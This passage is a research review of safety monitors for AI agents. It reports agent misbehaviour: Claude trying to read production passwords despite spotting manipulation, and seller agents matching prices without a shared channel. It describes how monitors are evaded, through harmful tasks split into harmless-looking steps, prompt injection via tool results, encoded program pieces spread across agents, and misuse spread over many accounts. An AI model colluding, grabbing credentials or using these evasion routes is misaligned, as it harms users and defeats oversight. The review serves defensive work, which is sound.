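In all these experiments, the agent could read its instructions, its earlier actions and the results, which gave it the information it needed. Better-trained versions of Claude used the same kind of information to behave well. The mismatch was that developers had taught the model mainly which requests to refuse in a conversation, then relied on that training to govern its actions over a whole run with tools.

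Giving a monitor a wider view changes what it can catch but not the agent's tendencies. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their models without oversight, with silent logging, and with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. With an ordinary system prompt, blocking reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. In one run, Claude identified a manipulation attempt, decided to let the access controls determine what was permitted, and tried to read four production passwords and keys.

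Training therefore reduces how often an agent attempts harmful actions, while monitoring stops some of the attempts it still makes. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 20 of every 100 risky runs and a monitor stops 90% of the attempts, so two get through. If better training cuts the attempts to two, the same monitor will let through 0.2 on average, and the agent will also be safer where there is no monitor.

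A monitor can help fix the model if developers train the model on the failures the monitor catches. *Beyond Task Completion* describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's own failures into examples of how to correct them. The results from Claude suggest that such examples should also explain why the action was wrong and cover situations well beyond the one the monitor caught.

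## Monitors that judge one step of a longer task

Many monitors judge one message or tool call at a time, so they can miss a harmful task that has been split into harmless-looking steps (decomposition). Agents have the same weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, they refused harmful tasks far more often when given the whole task than when given it as subtasks. Showing a monitor the whole run helps, but the monitor must also check for the right thing. It often raises the alarm well before the agent does any harm.

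### Estimating how close a run is to a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori call failures like the leak in their customer-feedback example *safety drift*. Whether a run fits their definition depends on how much of the run counts as each action's immediate context.

Their monitor tracks the data and tools an agent has used, and also whether the agent's actions can be undone. Twelve rules map this record to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run counts as violated once the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The monitor works like Schneider's two-state machine, but with more states.

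From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move between levels in one step. An agent at the critical level has about a 7% chance per step of reaching a violation and otherwise stays where it is. Its chance of a violation within five steps is therefore:

1 − 0.93<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.30

Oddly, the chance was higher at the mild level, at 46%. Runs at that level came disproportionately from communication tasks, which all ended in a violation. When the researchers estimated each type of task separately, runs at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps on communication tasks and under 5% on technical ones.

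The monitor raised flags an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Early warning was easy in communication tasks because a flag at any point in a run was bound to be correct. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model, in which every level can lead to a violation and no step can undo one, so a run that never ends must reach one. But the recorded runs lasted about eight steps on average, and most of the technical ones ended safely.

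### Judging the subtasks together

Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues built a dataset called DecomposedHarm to test *sequential monitors*. After each request, a sequential monitor estimates the probability that the user's requests so far serve a harmful goal, and it stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, the original experiments covered ten monitor models, and a small model with a well-designed prompt beat reasoning models at a much lower cost.

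The agent part of DecomposedHarm has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task has 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. A monitor succeeds if it flags the conversation at or before that request, so it gets full credit even for flagging the first request, when there may be no evidence of harm yet.

Pramod and colleagues ran nine of the original prompts on new transcripts based on these tasks, using Google's open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The simplest prompt caught 94.4% of the harmful tasks while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. Prompts with worked examples did worse because they led the monitor to give its highest score to between 10% and 31% of harmless tasks, so no threshold could bring false alarms under the 10% limit.

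Asking Gemma to reason step by step made the monitor's output 49 to 80 times as long but raised its AUC by only 0.01 to 0.04. With another open model, Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC. Cheap monitors can therefore do well on decomposed tasks, and more reasoning helps little.

Rereading the conversation also takes more compute. Over a 30-message run, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, about 15 times as many as a monitor that reads each message once.

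### From the first harmful commitment to the final act

Pramod and colleagues built 6,219 transcripts to test monitors on decomposition and prompt injection together, and to measure whether and when a monitor raises a flag. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's requests, so they had Gemma write the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. They also made 582 longer versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 versions in which the agent refuses partway through.

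For prompt injection, they started from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and a tool result contains an attacker's instruction. They cut each run at about the point where the agent had read that instruction and had Gemma write the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 transcripts, and in 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

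The *harm window* starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message example, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data one request at a time. The agent drafts an email asking employees for their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window was 10 messages for decomposed tasks and 2 for injections.

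If *t*\* is the message at which a monitor first raises a flag and *W* is the harm window, the aim is to maximise

P(t\* falls in W | the run is harmful)

while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

### The same model with different views and questions

Most of the monitors in the experiment were the same model with different instructions. The table shows the AUC of five monitors based on Gemma.

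| What the monitor sees | What it rates | Decomposed tasks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole run so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole run so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Suspicious quotes that another call to the model picked from the run | The agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 0.990 |
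| User messages and tool results so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.945 | 0.511 |

The monitors in the top two rows differ in both what they see and what they are asked, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the whole run. When both monitors rated the agent's action, seeing the whole run raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.952 on decomposed tasks and from 0.921 to 0.985 on injections. The poor result on injections came from asking about intent. When both monitors saw the whole run, asking about the action instead lowered the AUC by 0.008 on decomposed tasks and raised it by 0.464 on injections.

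The reason is that every injection transcript contains the attacker's instruction, even when the agent ignores it and the run is harmless. A monitor that rates the intent of everything in the run therefore finds something malicious in both the harmful and the harmless transcripts. Gemma gave the top score to 63% of the harmless injection transcripts, so no threshold could bring false alarms below 63%. The two groups differ in what the agent does next, which is the subject of the other question.

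The pattern held for other models. Across nine models that saw the whole run, the AUC on injections was between 0.50 and 0.71 when they were asked about intent and between 0.81 and 0.99 when they were asked about the action. Model size mattered more for injections than for decomposition. A Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters had an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposed tasks with either question. On injections, its AUC was 0.81 when it rated the action, compared with 0.98 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

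The question about intent probably worked on decomposed tasks because the harmless tasks in that comparison were ordinary and contained no malicious requests. A monitor could therefore tell the groups apart by content alone.

### Flags that come before the harm

A monitor can be good at detecting harmful tasks but still flag them at the wrong time. The next table shows how often four of the Gemma monitors flagged harmful decomposed tasks and how often the first flag fell inside the harm window.

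| Monitor | Flagged at any point | Flagged first in the window | The same, with a threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole run, intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Whole run, action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Selected quotes, behaviour | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

The middle column uses the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator couldn't know beforehand. Setting the threshold on separate harmless runs gives the lower figures in the last column. With thresholds set this way, even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window in fewer than 40% of harmful tasks.

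With thresholds set in advance, each of these monitors flagged at most 3% of harmful runs late. Nearly all the badly timed flags came before the window, when there was still time to prevent the harm. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking for a target's login details. Two were on actions that were already harmful, so the label was a little late, and one had no good reason. An operator who wants to stop a deceptive email at the draft would count most of these flags as successes.

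The monitor that rated intent scored low in large part because it judged every message, so it often flagged the user's request just before the agent committed to carrying it out. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of flags in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

Researchers disagree about how early a monitor should act. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat 3.7 steps of warning as a strength, while Pramod and colleagues would give no credit for a flag that came before the agent's first harmful commitment. *PASTABench* (2026) labels the earliest round with a clear sign of risk, and its monitor decides after each round whether to continue or interrupt. *StepSafe* (2026) gives no credit for prevention if the monitor first steps in after the last action it could have prevented.

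An early flag is a problem mainly when a harmless run begins the same way as a harmful one. For example, a company's security team may draft a deceptive email to train its own staff. The 10% limit on false alarms doesn't account for this problem well, because most of the harmless runs in the benchmark are ordinary tasks that don't resemble the start of an attack.

Timing is also difficult when nobody is attacking the agent. In *HINTBench* (2026), which covers runs where the agent itself creates the risk, several strong models recognised risky runs well but were much worse at identifying the risky step. *Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses timing in training by using complete runs to train a monitor that sees only the run so far, and gives mathematical bounds on the monitor's rates of false alarms and missed cases. An operator can learn from these bounds how often the monitor will be wrong, but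 somebody still has to decide which runs needed an intervention.

### Flags on refusals

The transcripts with refusals test whether a monitor responds to harmful requests or to harmful actions. Each copies a harmful run up to some point, after which the agent refuses to continue. Pramod and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, then applied that threshold to runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

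The Gemma monitor that rated intent flagged 95% of these runs. It gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10, probably because a refusal to help with fraud confirms that the user's requests look like fraud. Its AUC for telling the harmful runs from the matching refusals was only 0.586, so its success on decomposed tasks depended on the harmless tasks containing no malicious requests.

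The monitor that rated the agent's current action did better, with an AUC of 0.834, and gave the refusals an average score of 1. But it still flagged 47% of the runs, always before the agent refused. These flags fell on the same preparatory steps that produced early flags in the harmful runs. Both problems therefore arise largely because the monitor reacts to preparation, before it is clear whether the agent will go through with the harm.

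Whether a flag on a refusal is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. *RePolicy* (2026) labels a run safe if the agent refuses or ignores a harmful request. This makes sense for a monitor that blocks actions, since a refusal leaves nothing to block. An operator trying to find malicious users may still want the flag, because the user asked for something harmful. But if the same reviewers handle flags on refusals and flags on attacks that are succeeding, the refusals take up time they need for the attacks.

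### Checking each tool call before it runs

To prevent harm, a monitor has to judge at least the risky actions one at a time, before they take effect. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built a guard that checks every tool call before the software carries it out. Its judgement depends on more than the call:

y<sub>t</sub> = f(a<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, u, T)

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the proposed call, H<sub>t</sub> is everything the agent has done and read so far, *u* is the user's request and *T* describes the available tools. The guard judges one step, but its input includes the whole trajectory so far. Step checks like this one and the one in *StepGuard* are therefore compatible with the evidence for wide views.

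The guard answers three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. In training, each wrong answer cost it a third of the reward. This makes it consider the agent's action separately from the malicious text around it. Mou and colleagues tested it on 1,220 individual steps from AgentDojo, which was not part of its training data. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

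| Guard | Unsafe steps flagged (of 352) | Safe steps flagged (of 868) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSafe's guard | 315 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 352 | 540 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard | 6 | 13 |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that many guards judged a harmless call unsafe if a malicious instruction appeared anywhere in the history. Pramod and colleagues found the same confusion between content and action. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were trained to judge chat messages, missed most of the unsafe steps.

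The response to a flag also matters. Mou and colleagues compared a system that ends the run with one that tells the agent why the call looks unsafe and lets it try again. Both used ToolSafe's guard, but the first also had a separate input filter. The table shows how often agents under attack carried out the attacker's task and how often they completed the user's.

| Agent and response to a flag | Attacker's task carried out | User's task completed |
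|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| GPT-4o, end the run | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| GPT-4o, explain and continue | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no guard | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, end the run | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, explain and continue | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Having the guard explain the problem to the agent prevented almost as many attacks as ending the run, and the agents completed more of their users' tasks. The explanation seems to have led GPT-4o to resume work that the attack had interrupted. Qwen's completion rate was about the same as without a guard, so feedback mainly avoided the loss of tasks that ending the run would have caused. In a separate test with Qwen, the attacker succeeded in 7% of cases when the agent received the guard's full analysis and in 26% when it received only a safety rating.

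Explaining why the guard flagged a step helps an agent that an attacker has misled. If the user is the attacker, the explanation also reveals which step it was, so ending the run may be better. An early flag is less disruptive if the agent can explain itself or choose another action.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) criticises checks that run after the agent has proposed an action, because they add a step to every action and require the guard to understand each system's tools and formats. The paper's alternative compresses the run so far into a short internal signal and feeds it to the model before the model chooses its next action. In tests on three small open models, decomposition attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time with this method, compared with about 20% to 34% with the strongest competing defence. The tests did not include ToolSafe's guard, so they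 don't show which approach is better. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that uses another developer's model over the internet normally doesn't have.

### General models and specialised guards

A company can buy or download a guard model, which is made for safety checks, or ask a general-purpose model to act as the judge. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 general-purpose models with 7 guard models on more than 1,000 agent runs. They started with runs in which an agent had completed its task correctly, then used a program to insert a problem at a chosen step and cut the run off there, so they knew exactly where each problem was.

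The general models consistently did better. Success correlated strongly (0.79) with how well a model handled structured data, such as the text of tool calls, and hardly at all with how well it resisted jailbreaks. Detection improved later in the runs, when the models had more of the agent's behaviour to judge.

The importance of structured data may partly reflect the choice of problems. Seven of the twelve types are errors in how agents use tools or how developers describe them, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a missing data type. A judge needs to read tool descriptions carefully to find these errors, but recognising theft or fraud takes other abilities.

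Pramod and colleagues also found that specialised guards did worse on injections, but they attribute this to what the guards look for. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on decomposed tasks and 0.803 on injections. None of its categories of harmful content covers an assistant that follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing its categories with the benchmark's raised the AUC on decomposed tasks to 0.928 and left the AUC on injections almost unchanged. Presenting tool results as separate messages didn't help either, but that experiment changed only the layout of the text, so a guard better at reading tool calls might still have caught more.

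### Limits of synthetic transcripts

Gemma wrote all the new agent messages and tool results in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, and it was also the main monitor. Other monitor models produced the same broad pattern, but they all read Gemma's text. A real tool may return confusing output or an error, and a real agent may write much less about its plans.

The injection transcripts could make detection too easy because the researchers accepted a harmful transcript only if the agent, in its first step after deciding to obey, named the attacker's target or said it was following the planted instruction. An agent that did neither would give a monitor less evidence, especially a monitor that sees only the current message.

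For decomposed tasks, the researchers gave Gemma the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user's requests required it. They then regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without giving Gemma the goal. The AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, so this leak probably doesn't explain the monitors' success.

The timing results depend on where another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that each harm window began in the decomposed tasks. When an OpenAI model independently labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose exactly the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, and that judgement also determines whether an early flag was a mistake.

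The runs are also short. Those based on DecomposedHarm average about 30 messages, or 42 with harmless requests mixed in. *StepSafe* notes that existing benchmarks contain few actions before the harm. A longer run gives a monitor more evidence, but also more text to search and more chances to raise a false alarm.

A 10% limit on false alarms is also generous for a real service, where misuse is rare. When Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit, five of six combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless runs received the highest possible score.

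## Groups of agents whose messages each pass inspection

A monitor that follows one agent's whole run can still miss harm when several agents share the work, because the harm may exist only in the combined result. For example, one agent may fetch data, another may write part of a document, and a third may put the parts together. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) studies an attack that plants pieces of a password-stealing program in the messages of three agents. A final agent then combines the pieces and runs the program.

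Hu and Wang call an attack *locally benign* if each piece is harmless in the form the monitor sees, but the combination is harmful. A monitor can still catch such an attack if the pieces look odd, but it fails when they look like ordinary messages. It can catch only what it can tell apart from harmless traffic in its view, a limit Hu and Wang call the *observability boundary*.

### The most that one message can reveal

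The boundary has an exact form, which uses *total variation distance*. Let P be the distribution of messages in attacks and Q the distribution in harmless runs. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of messages A:

TV(P, Q) = max<sub>A</sub> [P(A) − Q(A)]

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Hu and Wang prove that if the distance is at most ε, any detector that sees only one message satisfies:

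recall − false-positive rate ≤ ε

To prove this limit, let A be the set of messages that the detector flags. The detector's recall is P(A) and its false-positive rate is Q(A). The difference between them can't exceed the largest difference between P and Q on any set, which is at most ε. A randomized detector is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the same limit applies.

With ε at 0.05, recall is at most 6% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the AUC is at most about 0.55. A larger model or more training can't raise these limits, because they depend only on the messages.

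An operator could check all three messages and raise an alarm if any is flagged. That increases the limit on recall to 18%, but the false-positive rate can rise to 3%.

Messages that carry no evidence of harm individually can reveal it when combined. Suppose two agents each report one coin flip. In harmless runs the coins always differ, with heads–tails and tails–heads equally likely. In harmful runs they always match, with two heads and two tails equally likely. Either report alone is therefore heads half the time in both kinds of run, but the two reports together show which kind it is.

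| | First coin is heads | Second coin is heads | Coins match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Harmful runs | 50% | 50% | Always |

Each coin on its own is fair in both harmless and harmful runs, so ε is 0 and even the best possible judge of one coin can only guess. A judge who sees both coins is never wrong, because the coins always differ in harmless runs and always match in harmful ones. Combining separate alarms carelessly can be worse than guessing. For example, an alarm that sounds when either coin is heads would sound in every harmless run but in only half of the harmful ones.

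### Agents that are safe alone

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result about approving agents instead of messages. For example, suppose sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program only if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so only if it gets a 2. All four agents are safe alone. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1.

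A certifier that approves agents one by one has the same problem as separate classifiers for questions and answers. It can block the pairing of sender 1 with receiver 1 only by rejecting one of them, which also blocks a safe pairing.

A tester could expose the receivers as dangerous by sending them every number, but this would not work on another pair of agents that Franco and Gershenson construct, in which neither agent ever runs a dangerous program, whatever message it receives. One agent runs the first half of the dangerous program and passes the result to the other, which runs the second half. A monitor that read both agents' histories could in principle put the halves together, but the agents may belong to different companies, each with its own safeguards, and then nobody would see both histories.

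*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the same point about capabilities. Two agents may each hold one of two capabilities that together allow something forbidden. Spera, who works at a company, describes a patent-pending method for checking such combinations. In 42.6% of 900 ordinary multi-tool runs, Spera found steps that required several prerequisites together. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but it doesn't show how often they are dangerous.

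*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises companies to test how agents behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Developers had done little of this testing by August 2026. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' published model reports, apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

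### A benchmark that length alone can nearly solve

To find out whether real monitors run into the boundary, researchers need to know what evidence those monitors use, which benchmark scores often don't show. *R-Judge* (2024) is a collection of agent records that trained annotators labelled safe or unsafe. Hu and Wang gave a classifier only the length of each record, and it scored an AUC of 0.940. When they tested it on attacks of the same length as the harmless records, its AUC fell to 0.50.

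A monitor with a high score on R-Judge may therefore have learned little about safety. Researchers still use R-Judge. For example, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tests detectors on 116 of the benchmark's 571 records.

LinuxArena, a benchmark in which agents work in live software environments, has the same problem as R-Judge. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that the number of actions in a run was enough to separate attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.947. But a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a monitor relies on it. Among runs with commands of similar length, an existing monitor still scored 0.896, while command length scored only 0.607.

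### The same harm with less evidence in each piece

Hu and Wang therefore built a test that kept the combined program the same but varied how much of it showed in each piece. They compared three monitors. The first looks for a visible path by which untrusted data reaches a sensitive action, the second scores single messages on features such as length and suspicious words, and the third looks at the combination. The table shows each monitor's AUC.

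| What each piece shows | Data-path monitor | Single-message monitor | Monitor of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible data path | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.00 |
| No path, but clearly unusual text | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slightly unusual text | 0.50 | 0.63–0.71 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary-looking text | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last column is a control rather than a realistic defence, because Hu and Wang had planted a marker that identified for this monitor which pieces belonged together. The single-message monitor got much worse but stayed slightly above chance. By the bound, its AUC of 0.60 means the distance was still at least 0.10, so the pieces still carried some evidence.

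Detection did fall to chance in a second test, which used the trained prompt-injection detector that comes with the AgentDojo benchmark. When Hu and Wang only split the attack, the detector's AUC was still 0.82 to 0.84, but it fell to about 0.50 when they also made the pieces look ordinary.

Running the same detector on all the pieces joined into one text didn't help. The AUC stayed at about 0.50 because the joined text was longer but still looked ordinary. A monitor that checked whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into one object scored 1.00. As with the coins, the evidence was in how the pieces fitted together, so a monitor has to check for that relation as well as have access to all the pieces.

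### Monitors of the combined result

Hu and Wang also built a monitor that checks the combined result without needing a planted marker. They trained it only on harmless runs, and it flags combinations that look unusual, mainly because they resemble code. Its mean AUC across four versions of the attack was 0.874, while the single-message monitor scored between 0.48 and 0.50.

The monitor caught only 6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, 25% at 5%, and 36% at 10%. An office that uses agents to write software could not use it, because it scored real code as more suspicious than the attack. Its AUC fell to 0.090 when the harmless runs included ordinary programming.

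The comparison also doesn't show that a monitor needed to see the pieces together. Each piece contained a readable slice of the program, and a simple probe that looked for code in single messages scored 1.000. The single-message monitor that scored near 0.50 did so because it was weak, not because it read messages one at a time.

Hu and Wang also ran a check that varied the number of pieces, and it has a similar problem. With two, three or five pieces, the single-message monitor had an AUC of 0.000, meaning that it rated the attacks less suspicious than the harmless runs essentially every time. It caught no attacks, but reversing its scores would have caught nearly all of them, so the pieces were easy to distinguish from ordinary messages.

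None of this affects the proof, which assumes that the pieces are hard to distinguish. The best evidence that an attack can meet this condition is the AgentDojo test, where the detector gave the attack's pieces an average score of 0.046 and harmless tool results 0.049. A different detector might still find something that this one missed.

Hu and Wang also tested whether monitors could stop the attack, running it 50 times on each of four open models. With ordinary-looking pieces, the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, and neither the data-path monitor nor the single-message monitor made any difference. A gate that decoded the combined pieces before the program ran blocked every attack. But Hu and Wang had set up the gate knowing which family of encodings the attacker used, which a real defender usually wouldn't know, and they present the result as a best case.

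Without that information, seeing everything helped little:

| Monitor that sees all the pieces | Attacks blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Reads them without decoding | 0 |
| Tries standard decoders | 0 |
| Asks a language model to reconstruct the program | 6 |
| Trained prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| Gate told the family of encodings | 50 |

The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the harmless runs. Something in the system has to decode the program before it can run, so a check just before execution might not require knowing the encoding in advance, but Hu and Wang's gate didn't work that way.

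The main experiments cover one kind of harm, a program for stealing data, split into three pieces within a single session. The monitor that looks for code structure doesn't carry over to other harms. A version of the monitor scored 0.406, below chance, when the pieces formed a harmful instruction in ordinary language.

### Private facts and prices

Pieces that contain no code can also combine to cause harm. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), each of several agents holds a harmless table, such as customers' names, their purchases or their insurance claims. Someone who questions all the agents can combine the answers and learn that a named customer with no diagnosis is monitoring their heart at home. The experiment included matching cases where the combined answer was harmless, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

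The table shows how often the questioner failed to get the answer when the agents ran on the open model Qwen3-32B. The difference between the two rates corresponds to recall minus false-positive rate in Hu and Wang's bound. The last column gives the same difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the agents decide | Sensitive fact protected | Harmless answer lost | Difference (points) | Gemini (points) |
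|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each considers only its own data | 31.1% | 31.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Each also guesses what the questioner is after | 88.8% | 42.9% | 45.9 | 49.5 |
| Each votes several times by itself | 97.1% | 42.6% | 54.5 | 53.7 |
| All share their histories and vote | 86.5% | 29.8% | 56.7 | 59.6 |

Agents that considered only their own data gave no protection beyond chance. A wider view helped, but the agents in the two middle rows protected most of the facts without one. They saw only their own conversations and a list of sensitive combinations, so the questions themselves must have revealed something about their purpose.

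Sharing histories added only 2 to 6 points to the difference, compared with agents that voted alone, and its main benefit was that fewer harmless requests failed. With GPT-5, sharing histories did slightly worse than guessing the questioner's aim. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan in every case, so the results show how well the agents resist someone who already knows what to ask.

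Sometimes no attacker is involved. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. Each listing was only a price, so a monitor that checked listings one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Competing shops often charge the same price too, so a monitor that saw every listing would still need to compare the prices with the sellers' costs.

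## Misuse divided among many sessions and accounts

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes carrying out several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

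The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its "sustained nature". It then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic didn't say which safeguards had examined the requests and let them through, how long the campaign had run, how many accounts the group used or how the group divided the work among them.

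These gaps matter because the campaign has two plausible explanations. If each session really looked harmless, no check on a single session could have caught the campaign, which is a level mismatch. But the story about security testing might also have fooled a monitor that covered every session, since the activity alone wouldn't show whether the targets had agreed to it. Anthropic's response addressed the first possibility and part of the second. The company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to investigate attacks spread across many sessions.

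### What Anthropic has found since

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show what people can achieve by dividing the work, but Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they can't show how common divided misuse is or how much of it goes unnoticed.

One Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 organisations to build spying software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the project into ordinary-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions, although Anthropic gives no rate for these. A group in Yemen similarly divided its work on guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group later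 test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

An account often doesn't correspond to one person, as four of the cases show:

| Who used Claude | Accounts | What one account's records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A producer of fake news in Bangladesh | 29, used in rotation | Part of one person's output |
| A political hacker in Europe | Other people's, through stolen access keys | The hacker's requests mixed with the owner's |
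| Customers of an unauthorised reseller | One, shared by more than a dozen customers | Unrelated people's work |
| The Chinese company Alibaba | More than 3,500 | A tiny part of up to 3 million exchanges a day |

Alibaba was collecting Claude's answers, including its reasoning, to train its own models without permission. A single answer to a programming question is of little use to a competitor, but Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges in about three months. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

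A check on single messages can still start a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but finding the platform took an investigation. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

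In another case, a monitor could have detected the misuse by connecting requests within a single account. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, tasks that Anthropic describes as individually mundane. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

### A memory for each user

One remedy is a *stateful monitor*, which keeps evidence from earlier messages, sessions or accounts so that a user's requests can be judged together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to test this approach in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They had a model write dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security. They kept a question only if Claude refused it, weak models usually got it wrong, and several strong models agreed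 on the answer when they did answer. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions.

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused most of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did little better than guessing on its own. But it got 50.6% right when it split each question into harmless-looking parts, asked GPT-5 those parts, and worked out the final answer itself.

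The parts were hard to recognise one at a time. Even after training on examples of the attack, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of only 0.76 at distinguishing parts of harmful questions from parts of harmless ones. Its AUC for ordinary jailbreak prompts was 0.89.

The researchers then gave the monitor a memory that stored each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and a model judged them together. Storing the latest prompts instead would have let a user push out the harmful ones by asking enough harmless questions. The memory raised Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. Adding many harmless questions still raised every classifier's false-positive rate.

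This memory is kept separately for each account, so it starts empty whenever the attacker opens a new one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that opening accounts takes money and effort, and that identity or payment checks could increase both. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh and Alibaba's thousands suggest that many attackers can currently manage this.

### A memory shared across accounts

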